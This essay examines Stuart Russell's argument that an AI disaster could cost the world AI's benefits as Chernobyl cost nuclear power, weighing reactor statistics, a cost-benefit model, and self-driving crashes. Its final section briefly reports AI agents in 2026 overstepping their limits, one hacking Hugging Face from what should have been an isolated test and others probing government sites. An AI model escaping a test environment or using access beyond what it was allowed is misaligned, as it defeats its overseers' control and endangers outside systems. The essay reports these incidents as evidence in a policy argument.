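# The Chernobyl analogy: how an AI disaster could cost the world AI's benefits

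## Russell's argument that without safety there are no benefits

The Chernobyl analogy compares artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear power. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argued that three reactor accidents, the worst of them at Chernobyl in 1986, deprived the world of much of the good that nuclear power could have done. He argued that the world will lose AI's benefits in the same way unless people control its risks. The underlying claim is that a technology loses its benefits if nobody controls its risks. If this is true, even someone who cares only about AI's benefits has a reason to want AI safe.

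Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded a research center on keeping AI compatible with human interests. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that over 1,300 universities use, according to the publisher's note in the 2023 reprint of Russell's later book, *Human Compatible*. The later book is about how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

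The accidents differ a good deal. A nuclear plant makes electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. Its fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if it loses cooling. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of one reactor's core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody died.

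In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a test. Explosions tore the reactor open, and a fire that burned for days spread radioactive material over much of Europe. About thirty workers and firefighters died within a few months; estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, and a tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

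### The reply to Etzioni and Zuckerberg

Russell made the argument in the sixth chapter of his book, in a section titled "Whataboutery", which means responding to any topic by asking about another. He complained that when anyone mentions the risks of advanced AI, someone asks about the benefits. He had in mind Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook. Etzioni had written that gloomy predictions often overlook AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Zuckerberg had said during a public quarrel with Elon Musk that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis.

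Both had a serious point about delay. In the Future of Life Institute's debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), the psychologist Steven Pinker said that traffic accidents kill a million and a quarter people a year. If driverless cars prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean some 125,000 more deaths. Etzioni also thought the danger remote. In his 2016 survey of AI researchers, 67.5% of respondents put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, more than 25 years away. On that view, alarm about a distant and speculative risk could delay benefits that are near and fairly certain.

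Russell called this reasoning "precisely backwards", for two reasons. First, if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have an economic or social motive to build it, and the danger would never arise. Second, if people fail to reduce the risks, "there will be no benefits". Only the second reason makes the benefits depend on safety. The first supports the weaker claim that people who worry about AI already take its benefits for granted.

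Russell's evidence for the stronger claim is the history of nuclear power. He wrote that the three accidents had "greatly reduced" the potential benefits of nuclear power and severely curtailed the industry's growth. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990. Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland had announced that they would close their reactors and build no more. By his figure, the world had commissioned new plants since 1990 at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl.

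### How the argument developed

Three years earlier, Russell had used the same history for a more modest purpose. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, wrote *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (*MIT Technology Review*, November 2016) in reply to an article in which Etzioni had made his point about medical errors and car accidents. They compared his point to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They added that Chernobyl suggests it is unwise to claim that a powerful technology carries no risk. This argument supports acknowledging a technology's risks while still wanting its benefits, but it does not claim that the accident deprived the world of nuclear electricity. In a response published with their article, Etzioni stressed their common ground, including the need to assess claims about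 AI risk using data.

By October 2019, Russell had explicitly argued that without safety there are no benefits, both in his book and in a magazine article adapted from it. The article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (*IEEE Spectrum*), repeats the Chernobyl passage with a different statistic. Instead of the rate at which new plants came into service, it gives the net capacity added each year, which is the generating capacity of new reactors minus that of reactors closed. Russell wrote that this figure from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of its level just before Chernobyl. The two measures are not interchangeable, and how well either fits the record is a separate question.

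Russell made the argument most fully in speech in his debate with Pinker, which the Future of Life Institute released on 15 June 2020. He called nuclear power an "object lesson". His house in France ran mostly on cheap, reliable, low-carbon nuclear electricity, but he said that Chernobyl had caused the industry as a whole to shrink by a factor of ten or more. He argued that ignoring AI's risks would forfeit its benefits, either because society would reject the technology or because people would have lost the power to reject it. Russell has since told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be what finally moves governments to regulate.

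### The premises

Russell never laid the argument out in steps. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Without precaution, a major AI accident is likely enough to matter.
2. Such an accident would sharply cut the use of AI.
3. The benefit lost in this way exceeds the cost of precaution.
4. Therefore anyone who wants AI's benefits should want AI to be safe.

Russell supported premise 1 by criticizing how engineers build AI. In what he calls the standard model, they give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a sufficiently capable machine will do harm in pursuing it. His example is social media, where companies set algorithms to maximize clicks. By his account, the algorithms learned to make users' tastes more extreme and so more predictable.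 Russell told Pinker that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI researcher, had said one would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a wrong objective on a global scale. When Russell asked about clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using them years ago because they were the incorrect objective.

Russell's social media story is good evidence that capable companies deploy systems with bad objectives. It is weaker evidence that a Chernobyl-style disaster could cost the world AI's benefits, because the harm he described built up gradually, with no single date or place, and huge numbers of people kept using social media.

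Premise 2 rests almost entirely on the nuclear precedent and Russell's own forecast. He told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings, and that if they could not find a remedy they would place "very strong restrictions on further development". In that case, humanity would survive but forfeit AI's benefits.

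Russell gave no estimate for premise 3, but he described what serious precaution might involve. At a workshop in 2018, his Berkeley center asked participants what they would do if they knew that superintelligence was a decade away. Russell answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose systems that act in the world and instead build an "Oracle", a system that only answers questions. He thought developers might agree because an Oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars. But they would give up robots, assistants and many other products, so the cost of precaution could be large.

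Russell's conclusion is about "anyone", but a company's interests may differ from society's. A company pays the full cost of its own precautions, while an accident it causes also harms all its rivals. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast interview, Russell saw this shared harm as a motive for cooperation. He said makers of electrical goods supported common safety standards because a customer electrocuted by one firm's hair dryer was bad for every firm. The same facts can also tempt a company to leave the precautions to others, which is why the standards had to bind every firm.

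The argument also assumes that precautions work. Russell himself pointed out that the Japanese nuclear industry was sophisticated and concerned with safety, yet it still failed. If a safety effort gives up some of AI's benefits but barely lowers the chance of disaster, a disaster could still take away the rest.

Premise 2 concerns the use of a technology, but a disaster can destroy benefits in other ways. Extinction or any other existential catastrophe (an event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects) would end them altogether. In a backlash, the technology remains intact, but governments restrict it, investors withdraw and the public stops supporting it. Direct damage (deaths, ruined property and cleanup costs) counts against the benefits even if everyone keeps using the technology as before. Users can also lose trust in a technology without any new law, as when doctors stop consulting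 a diagnostic system after seeing it make bad mistakes.

Russell's phrase "no benefits" is literally true only of extinction. The nuclear case mainly involves backlash, for which his own wording was "greatly reduced"; France still gets most of its electricity from reactors. Reactor accidents are evidence about how societies react to a disaster they survive. They provide very little evidence about the chance of one that nobody survives, and a reader already convinced of that danger doesn't need the nuclear precedent.

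### When safety pays: an illustration

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the role of premise 2. Suppose AI yields 1 unit of benefit a year for 40 years, and each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that removes 90% of the benefit from that year on. A safety program would reduce each year's benefit by 10% and lower the yearly chance of disaster to 0.2%.

Let p be the yearly chance of disaster, L the share of benefit that a disaster removes, and c the share that safety costs. The expected number of years free of disaster and its aftermath is

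S = (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁴⁰

and the expected total benefit is

(1 − c) × [40 − L × (40 − S)].

Without the program S is about 27.2, so on average nearly 13 of the 40 years fall after a disaster and yield only a tenth of a unit each. The total comes to 28.4. With the program S rises to 38.4 and the total to 34.7, even though safety has taken its tenth every year. Changing only L gives these results:

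| Benefit a disaster removes | Total without safety | Total with safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.7 | 35.9 |
| 35% | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 28.4 | 34.7 |
| 100% | 27.2 | 34.6 |

When the loss is above about 35%, more safety raises the total benefit a technology delivers, as the view called complementarity holds. Below that point, the familiar trade-off returns and more safety reduces the benefit. Etzioni and Zuckerberg would be right about a world in the top row, where society absorbs the accident and carries on. At a 90% loss, the program would be worth adopting even if it took a quarter of each year's benefit, but at a 10% loss it should take less than 3%.

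The result also depends on the other premises. If the yearly chance of disaster without the safety program were 0.5% instead of 2%, going without it would give 36.5 units at a 90% loss, more than the 34.7 with it. The program also has to reduce the risk enough. Cutting the yearly chance from 2% to 1% would give 30.1 units, still more than going without the program, but cutting it only to 1.5% would give 27.7, which is less. The calculation leaves out direct damage, and including it would strengthen the case for safety. It also assumes that lost benefits never return. If society became willing to use AI again after ten years, it would lose much less.

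### Pinker's objection

According to Russell, Pinker thinks the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will eliminate all serious risks from AI, so drawing attention to them is inappropriate and even counterproductive. If Pinker were right, premise 1 would fail, because people would take precautions without being warned.

Russell answered that this same culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. His main point, though, was that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how a system could fail and then find ways to prevent it. He wrote that relying on the culture while discouraging the warnings is like telling witnesses to a road accident not to call an ambulance because someone else will.

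This seems hard to dispute as an account of how engineers make things safe, and Pinker did not dispute it in the 2020 debate. He supported testing systems and anticipating their failures. But he objected to the kind of failure under discussion, such as a machine that gives everyone tumors in order to study cancer. He thought no competent engineer would give such a system control of anything without testing it. Russell had less faith in testing. He said Intel had checked its Pentium chip with billions of multiplications and still missed a flaw in the multiplication circuitry.

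Pinker also worried that the world can lose a technology to fear. He cited nuclear power, as well as genetically modified crops, which he thought governments had overregulated or banned out of worst-case fears. He said that the accident at Three Mile Island killed no one, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He called the reaction to Chernobyl "exactly how we should not deal with the dangers facing humanity." Russell was more sympathetic to voters in countries such as Germany and Italy, who had seen skilled engineers fail and could reasonably conclude that perfectly safe nuclear power was beyond human abilities.

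Russell and Pinker agreed that accidents had turned the public against nuclear power, but disagreed over whether the public had been right to turn away. Russell's argument holds in either case, because an irrational backlash destroys as much benefit as a rational one, and a developer who expects it has the same reason to avoid an accident. But Pinker's diagnosis adds a second remedy, teaching the public to keep accidents in proportion, and implies that vivid warnings about AI can themselves do harm. Russell had met a version of this worry in 2016, when advisers to the British prime minister David Cameron told him they feared that AI would suffer the same fate as genetically modified crops in Europe, where they thought regulation had come too early and gone too far. He granted that their concern had some validity.

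## Whether accidents stopped the growth of nuclear power

Russell's two statistics can differ because closures of old reactors lower the net capacity figure in *IEEE Spectrum* but not the commissioning rate in *Human Compatible*. Readers can check both against the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2020), which lists the number of construction starts, the number of reactors connected to the grid, and the capacity operating at year's end for each year from 1954 to 2019.

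### Russell's two figures

From 1981 to 1985, 131 reactors joined the grid, or 26.2 a year. From 1991 to 2018, the last full year before the book came out, 136 joined, or 4.9 a year. That is nearly a fifth of the earlier rate, not a tenth, and about a seventh of the record rate of 33 a year in 1984 and 1985. The rate falls to a tenth only if one compares the busiest years with the slowest decade. BMK, Austria's climate ministry, did roughly this when it noted that 33 reactors began generating the year before Chernobyl and that the industry later took a decade to complete 32.

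The magazine's figure is more accurate. World nuclear capacity rose from 133.0 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 1980 to 245.8 GW at the end of 1985, or 22.5 GW a year (a large reactor supplies about 1 GW). Between the end of 1990 and the end of 2010, it rose from 318.3 to 375.3 GW, or 2.9 GW a year, which is about an eighth of the earlier rate. If "just before Chernobyl" means only 1984 and 1985, when the world added 29.0 GW a year, the later rate was a tenth of the earlier one, as Russell wrote.

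Neither figure shows when the decline began, because reactors take so long to build. Half of the 85 reactors that joined the grid from 1986 to 1990 had taken 93 months or more, so construction of a typical reactor that came online in 1990 began in about 1982. The fall from 33 connections in 1985 to 10 in 1990 therefore largely reflects decisions utilities made before Chernobyl. Construction starts are a better guide to decisions at the time.

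| Period | Reactors started per year | Reactors connected per year | Net capacity added per year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 10.6 |
| 1976–80 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| 1981–85 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| 1986–90 | 7.8 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| 1991–2000 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 2001–10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2011–19 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 |

Reactor construction starts peaked at 43 in 1976 and dropped to 23 in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. About half of the total decline between the early 1970s and the 1990s came before Chernobyl, but the later fall was proportionally much steeper. Starts fell by 46% between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, and then by 81% between the early 1980s and the 1990s.

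### What had already slowed the industry

By 1979 the American nuclear industry had too much capacity and rising costs, according to Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. Demand for round-the-clock power had grown by 6–7% a year in the 1960s, but it began to fall after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Inflation and high interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than competing plants because so much of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 would have covered average consumption that year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

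Utilities had therefore begun canceling orders before any famous accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, cite an earlier count in which 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. They argue that the accident still made a great difference, because before it utilities had abandoned only three reactors under construction, compared with 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built reactor is far more expensive than canceling an order. But a utility with falling demand and rising interest payments might have abandoned one even without the accident.

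Construction costs rose as well, partly because of regulation. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, cite a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus as evidence that licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory refits contributed significantly to the rise. Regulators often changed the requirements while a plant was being built. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia grew from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors have cost about $2 billion each and taken four to six years to build. Organized opposition may also have raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants.

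An accident can raise a technology's costs by strengthening its opponents, who then win tighter regulation. When few nuclear plants are under construction, few workers know how to build them, and correcting their mistakes causes expensive delays, which can reduce construction further. So a study showing that high costs caused the slowdown does not by itself rule out accidents as an underlying cause.

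Other causes do not seem to have resulted from reactor accidents. Saudi Arabia tripled its oil output in 1985 and the price collapsed, so Chernobyl came just as fossil fuel was getting cheaper. A few years later the Soviet bloc broke up, and by 2010 energy use there had fallen back to the level of the 1970s. Mikhail Gorbachev, however, thought Chernobyl was perhaps the main cause of the Soviet collapse.

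### Estimates of the accidents' effect

Makarin and colleagues tried to measure Chernobyl's effect across the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. For each country, they compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident. On their simplest estimate, growth fell by 0.30 reactors per country per year. The estimated drop was 0.68 when they allowed for national income and 0.61 when they allowed for each country's long-run trend. It was much larger in democracies, at 0.70 to 1.19 reactors a year, than in other countries, where it ranged from zero to about 0.30.

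They think fossil fuel interests help explain the difference, since lobbying works better where politicians need votes and donations. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations more than other firms did. Members of Congress who received this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern absent before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make more speeches against nuclear energy than their colleagues did. If this is right, competitors who took advantage of public fear were partly responsible for the backlash.

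The study, still preliminary, gives better evidence about who opposed nuclear power than about how many reactors the world lost. Chernobyl happened in the same year for every country, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from that of cheap oil, slower demand or anything else that changed worldwide at about that time. The number of operating reactors also lags too far behind decisions to build. Csereklyei notes that no new American construction started for about 30 years after Three Mile Island. The American fleet was therefore bound to stop growing once utilities finished the reactors they had already begun, even without Chernobyl. Yet Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend and attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl.

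Csereklyei used a more responsive measure, the capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She tested the effects of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland. Only Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, and in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Energy consumption and a country's existing commitment to nuclear power also affected construction, while interest rates, inflation and national income had no significant effect. This is evidence against a purely financial explanation, though her study also has the problem that Chernobyl coincided with other worldwide changes.

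Her finding about Three Mile Island doesn't rule out a large effect within the United States, and Poberejsky and Gex reported one. They used synthetic control, a method that combines other countries into an artificial "United States" whose reactor fleet grew like the real one before 1979, and then compares the two. They concluded that without the accident the country could have had 200 more reactors today. But the method treats everything that set the United States apart after 1979 as an effect of the accident, including the cancellations and cost overruns that were already under way.

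The studies make it likely that Chernobyl reduced construction in much of the world and that Three Mile Island reduced it in the United States. The size of the reduction is much less certain. Estimates based on a continued boom are probably too high, because construction starts had already been falling for a decade.

### Countries that kept building and countries that stopped

Italy is the most direct case of an accident ending a national program. A 1987 referendum led the country to phase out its existing plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). However, the program was small. Its four reactors had a combined capacity of 1.4 GW, less than that of a single reactor of the largest modern type.

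Most of the 22 reactors France connected between 1986 and 2000 must have been under construction before Chernobyl, given how long they took to build, so they don't prove that a country could ignore the accident. By 2000 reactors supplied 76% of French electricity, which left little for new ones to replace. France shows that a country with a large nuclear program can finish the reactors it has started despite an accident elsewhere in Europe.

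Japan is a better test of whether a country would begin new reactors after Chernobyl. It connected 18 between 1991 and 2010, and they typically took about four years to build, so construction of nearly all of them began after 1986. South Korea connected another 12. Both countries have little fuel of their own. Earlier work that Csereklyei reviewed found that countries with insecure energy supplies are more likely to turn to nuclear power. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reported that among democracies, the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves, which had an alternative to nuclear power.

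Even some of the countries closest to the Chernobyl accident kept using nuclear power. Ukraine got 54% of its electricity from reactors in 2019. Russia became the leading exporter of nuclear plants, and the share of Russians who thought another disaster like Chernobyl was likely fell from 69% in 2000 to 30% in 2019, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Don’t let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power*.

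Fukushima had a different effect, shutting down existing reactors. Germany had decided in 2000 to give up nuclear power, but a later government extended its reactors' lives. Three days after the accident, that government canceled the extensions, and within three months it had committed to closing every reactor by 2022. Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors, and its nuclear output fell from 280 billion kilowatt-hours in 2010 to 4 billion in 2015. World nuclear capacity fell by 20 GW in 2011, according to the revised series in the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend*.

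Germany and Japan are the best evidence for Russell's premise that accidents reduce the use of a technology. Utilities there had already built the plants that closed and had customers for the power, so neither construction costs nor weak demand can explain the closures. Chernobyl supports the premise less, because world nuclear output kept rising after it, from 1,890 terawatt-hours in 1990 to 2,626 in 2005, as utilities finished reactors and kept old ones running. Outside Italy, the accident mostly prevented expansion.

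### What the world lost

Nuclear power benefits health mainly by reducing coal smoke. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a NASA estimate that reactors prevented perhaps 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing fossil fuels. Slower growth in nuclear power therefore probably meant more deaths from air pollution.

Makarin and colleagues put the loss since 1986 at 318 million years of life. From satellite measurements, they found that the air in nearby cities became cleaner when a nuclear plant opened, and they calculated that each additional plant would save about 816,000 years of life. They then multiplied this by the reactors that Chernobyl supposedly prevented:

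0.301 fewer reactors per country per year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

Another 389 reactors would nearly double the 443 operating worldwide at the end of 2019. The total is also too high because the calculation multiplies a count of single reactors by a pollution estimate for a whole plant, which may contain several. The satellite data start only in 2001, by which time power stations and demand had changed a good deal. Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the total literally.

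Even so, the estimated loss of life from unbuilt reactors far exceeds the accident's own toll. The Bulletin puts deaths from cancers caused by Chernobyl's radiation at 4,000 to 60,000. If 60,000 people each lost 40 years of life, the total would be 2.4 million years. The loss from unbuilt reactors would be larger even if the estimate of 318 million years were a hundred times too high. This holds only if fossil fuels supplied much of the electricity those reactors would have generated, as they usually did in the 1980s and 1990s.

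The accidents also did direct damage beyond the deaths they caused. The Soviet authorities and their successors moved some 336,000 people out of the contaminated area around Chernobyl, and most never returned. The cleanup cost an estimated $68 billion, and in 1991 Belarus spent 22% of its national budget dealing with the consequences. At Fukushima, the evacuation did more harm than the radiation, to which the authorities have attributed one worker's death.

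Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, whose 2022 study Makarin and colleagues summarize, examined what happened after Germany closed half of its nuclear plants following Fukushima. Power stations burned more fossil fuel, local air pollution rose, and the social cost was between three and eight billion euros a year. This estimate is firmer than any based on how many reactors the world might have built, because the German plants had been running.

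Poberejsky and Gex went furthest in the other direction, estimating that Three Mile Island led to 2.3 million premature deaths in the United States by 2020. That is more than NASA's estimate of the deaths that all the world's reactors had prevented by 2009. Their scenario requires reactors about three times as powerful as the real ones and a grid that is 94% nuclear, which is too far from anything the American industry had achieved to be very convincing.

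The slowdown may also have made nuclear power less safe. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors rose by almost four years more in democracies than elsewhere, because utilities kept old reactors running instead of replacing them with safer designs.

### Exits and returns since Russell wrote

When *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, Italy was the only country on Russell's list that had left nuclear power. At the end of that year, Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland were still running 24 reactors with 6% of the world's nuclear capacity, so their announced exits could account for only a small part of the worldwide slowdown. Such announcements are also unreliable. After Three Mile Island, Sweden decided to give up nuclear power by 2010, but ten of the twelve reactors it had in 1990 were still operating at the end of 2010.

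Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Belgium's lawmakers voted in May 2025 to repeal their 2003 phase-out law, as Canary Media reported, but three Belgian reactors still closed that year. Spain agreed with its utilities in 2019 to close its reactors between 2027 and 2035. Swiss voters banned new plants in 2017, but in August 2025 the government proposed lifting the ban. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 that would allow reactors again.

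Taiwan, which was not on the list, closed its last reactor in 2025. Jessica Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* attributes this mainly to politics: Taiwan's authoritarian government had built the plants, and the democratic opposition made rejecting them part of its identity.

Elsewhere, governments have returned to nuclear power. President Trump signed four executive orders in May 2025 to expand it, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has called Europe's retreat a "strategic mistake", according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). Electricity demand is growing again, partly because of AI. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in September 2019, but its owner, Constellation, announced in 2024 that it would restart the reactor to supply Microsoft's data centers.

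Most of the recovery so far has been in China. World nuclear output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association (2026), an industry body, but that was only 3% more than in 2010. Reactors supplied about 9% of the world's electricity, compared with 17.5% in 1996. Over two decades, the world opened 104 reactors and closed 101, while the number of reactors outside China fell by 48, according to World Nuclear Industry Status Report figures in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia (World Nuclear Association, *Global highlights for 2025*).

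Some of nuclear power's benefits were lost for good, while others were only delayed. The clean electricity that unbuilt or closed reactors would have supplied since the 1980s cannot be recovered, and people died from the smoke of the coal that replaced it. The technology survived, so countries that rejected it can still change their minds, but building reactors now costs them more because they no longer have enough people who know how to do it.

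## Whether an AI disaster would have the same effect

Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power because frightened people had ways to stop reactors. They could press regulators to withhold licenses or local governments to refuse to cooperate, and nervous lenders could stop funding a half-built plant. A backlash after an AI disaster would deprive the world of AI's benefits only if people had comparable ways to stop AI.

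### How fear stops a reactor, and whether it could stop AI

In a February 2026 essay that Gruber (2026) quotes, Jim Prosser compares the AI and nuclear industries' relations with the public. He argues that the disasters killed nuclear power, but that the industry had talked over the public for two decades, so the public didn't trust it when they came. In 1976 Alvin Weinberg, a pioneer of nuclear power, had already admitted that public acceptance was a question "we missed rather badly".

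AI companies start from a different position, because more than a billion people use AI. In 1979 hardly anyone dealt with a reactor directly, and coal plants could supply the same electricity. People who use AI every day can weigh bad news against their own experience, and they would notice if a government took AI away. Cars have stayed popular for similar reasons, despite road deaths.

Because nobody may run a reactor without a license, regulators could respond to the public's fear of reactors by withholding licenses. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator issued no new operating licenses for nearly a year. Most countries don't require a license to train or sell an AI model, though they can act afterwards. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four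 weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. The European Union's AI Act goes further and allows the European Commission to order a model off the market.

Local governments could also stop a reactor. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially, because the county refused to take part in the evacuation plan that federal rules required after Three Mile Island. The nearest equivalent for AI is a data center, which needs local permits, power and often water. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that an AI security breach in Australia had intensified scrutiny of data center approvals. But a town that blocks a data center doesn't prevent even its own residents from using AI, since servers elsewhere can do the work. Local opposition would have to be widespread to do more than raise costs.

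Insurers had limited power over reactors. When they would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, the US Congress capped operators' liability in 1957. AI developers can mostly operate without such cover, but many of their customers cannot. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If insurers widely adopted these exclusions after a disaster, hospitals and banks might give up AI that the law still allowed them to use.

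Investors feared putting money into nuclear plants because the rules could change before a plant earned anything. A data center takes much less time to build and can do other kinds of computing. Still, companies must pay to train a new model long before they can sell it, so a loss of investor confidence would harm the development of new models most.

### What would be hard to halt and what would not

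Reactors are few, and too large to hide or move, so a government that wants to close them knows where they are. AI is software, and some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

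Rivalry between states is another obstacle. Italy lost some electricity when it closed its reactors, but it did not fear that France would overtake it as a military power, as governments fear their rivals might with AI. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That same week, however, Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI's dangers. A disaster that frightened both governments might lead them to stop together, although each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

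Governments could stop the training of large new models much more easily than they could stop people from using the models that already exist. Only a few companies train the most capable models. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide.

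A backlash of this kind would resemble what happened after Chernobyl, when utilities kept running their reactors but started few new ones. People would keep existing AI but lose what developers would have built next. That would be a large loss if most of AI's benefits depend on future systems, and it is roughly what Russell forecast.

AI would be easier to restart than nuclear power, though. Countries that stop building reactors lose the workers who know how to build them. A stored model does not deteriorate, and its data center may still be standing. A halt would therefore be more likely to delay AI's benefits than to destroy them, but the delay could still lead to many deaths from disease or accidents that the halted systems would have prevented.

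### Two crashes in the self-driving car industry

Self-driving cars provide some direct evidence, because two companies had serious accidents while their rivals were developing the same technology.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticized Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

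Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars everywhere, and Arizona's governor barred them from the state's roads. Uber laid off about 300 workers in Arizona and resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash. In 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank still invested $1 billion in the self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. But at the end of 2020 Uber handed the unit to a smaller company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

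Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, lost more. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

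Neither accident stopped Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It opened a commercial ride service in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg's death in the same metropolitan area. It kept its permits in San Francisco when Cruise lost its own, and by the spring of 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

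The crashes are therefore good evidence that a careless developer can lose the benefits of its own technology, but not that everyone else will lose them too. The accidents also only partly explain what happened to the two companies. Both units were losing a great deal of money, and General Motors cited the time and money that a robotaxi business would need. Argo AI, a self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022 without any comparable accident.

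Regulators could single out Cruise because each company needed its own permit and because part of the complaint was about Cruise's conduct. Germany made no such distinction after Fukushima, when it closed plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. Scale may explain the difference. One person died in Tempe, in a country where about 40,000 people a year die on the roads. A faulty software update that made thousands of cars crash on the same morning would be more comparable to Chernobyl, and Waymo might not recover from that so easily.

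### The agent break-ins of 2026

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists similar disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and Google over the next two months. By mid-October, OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents of misbehavior. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that the company took months to discover or disclose them.

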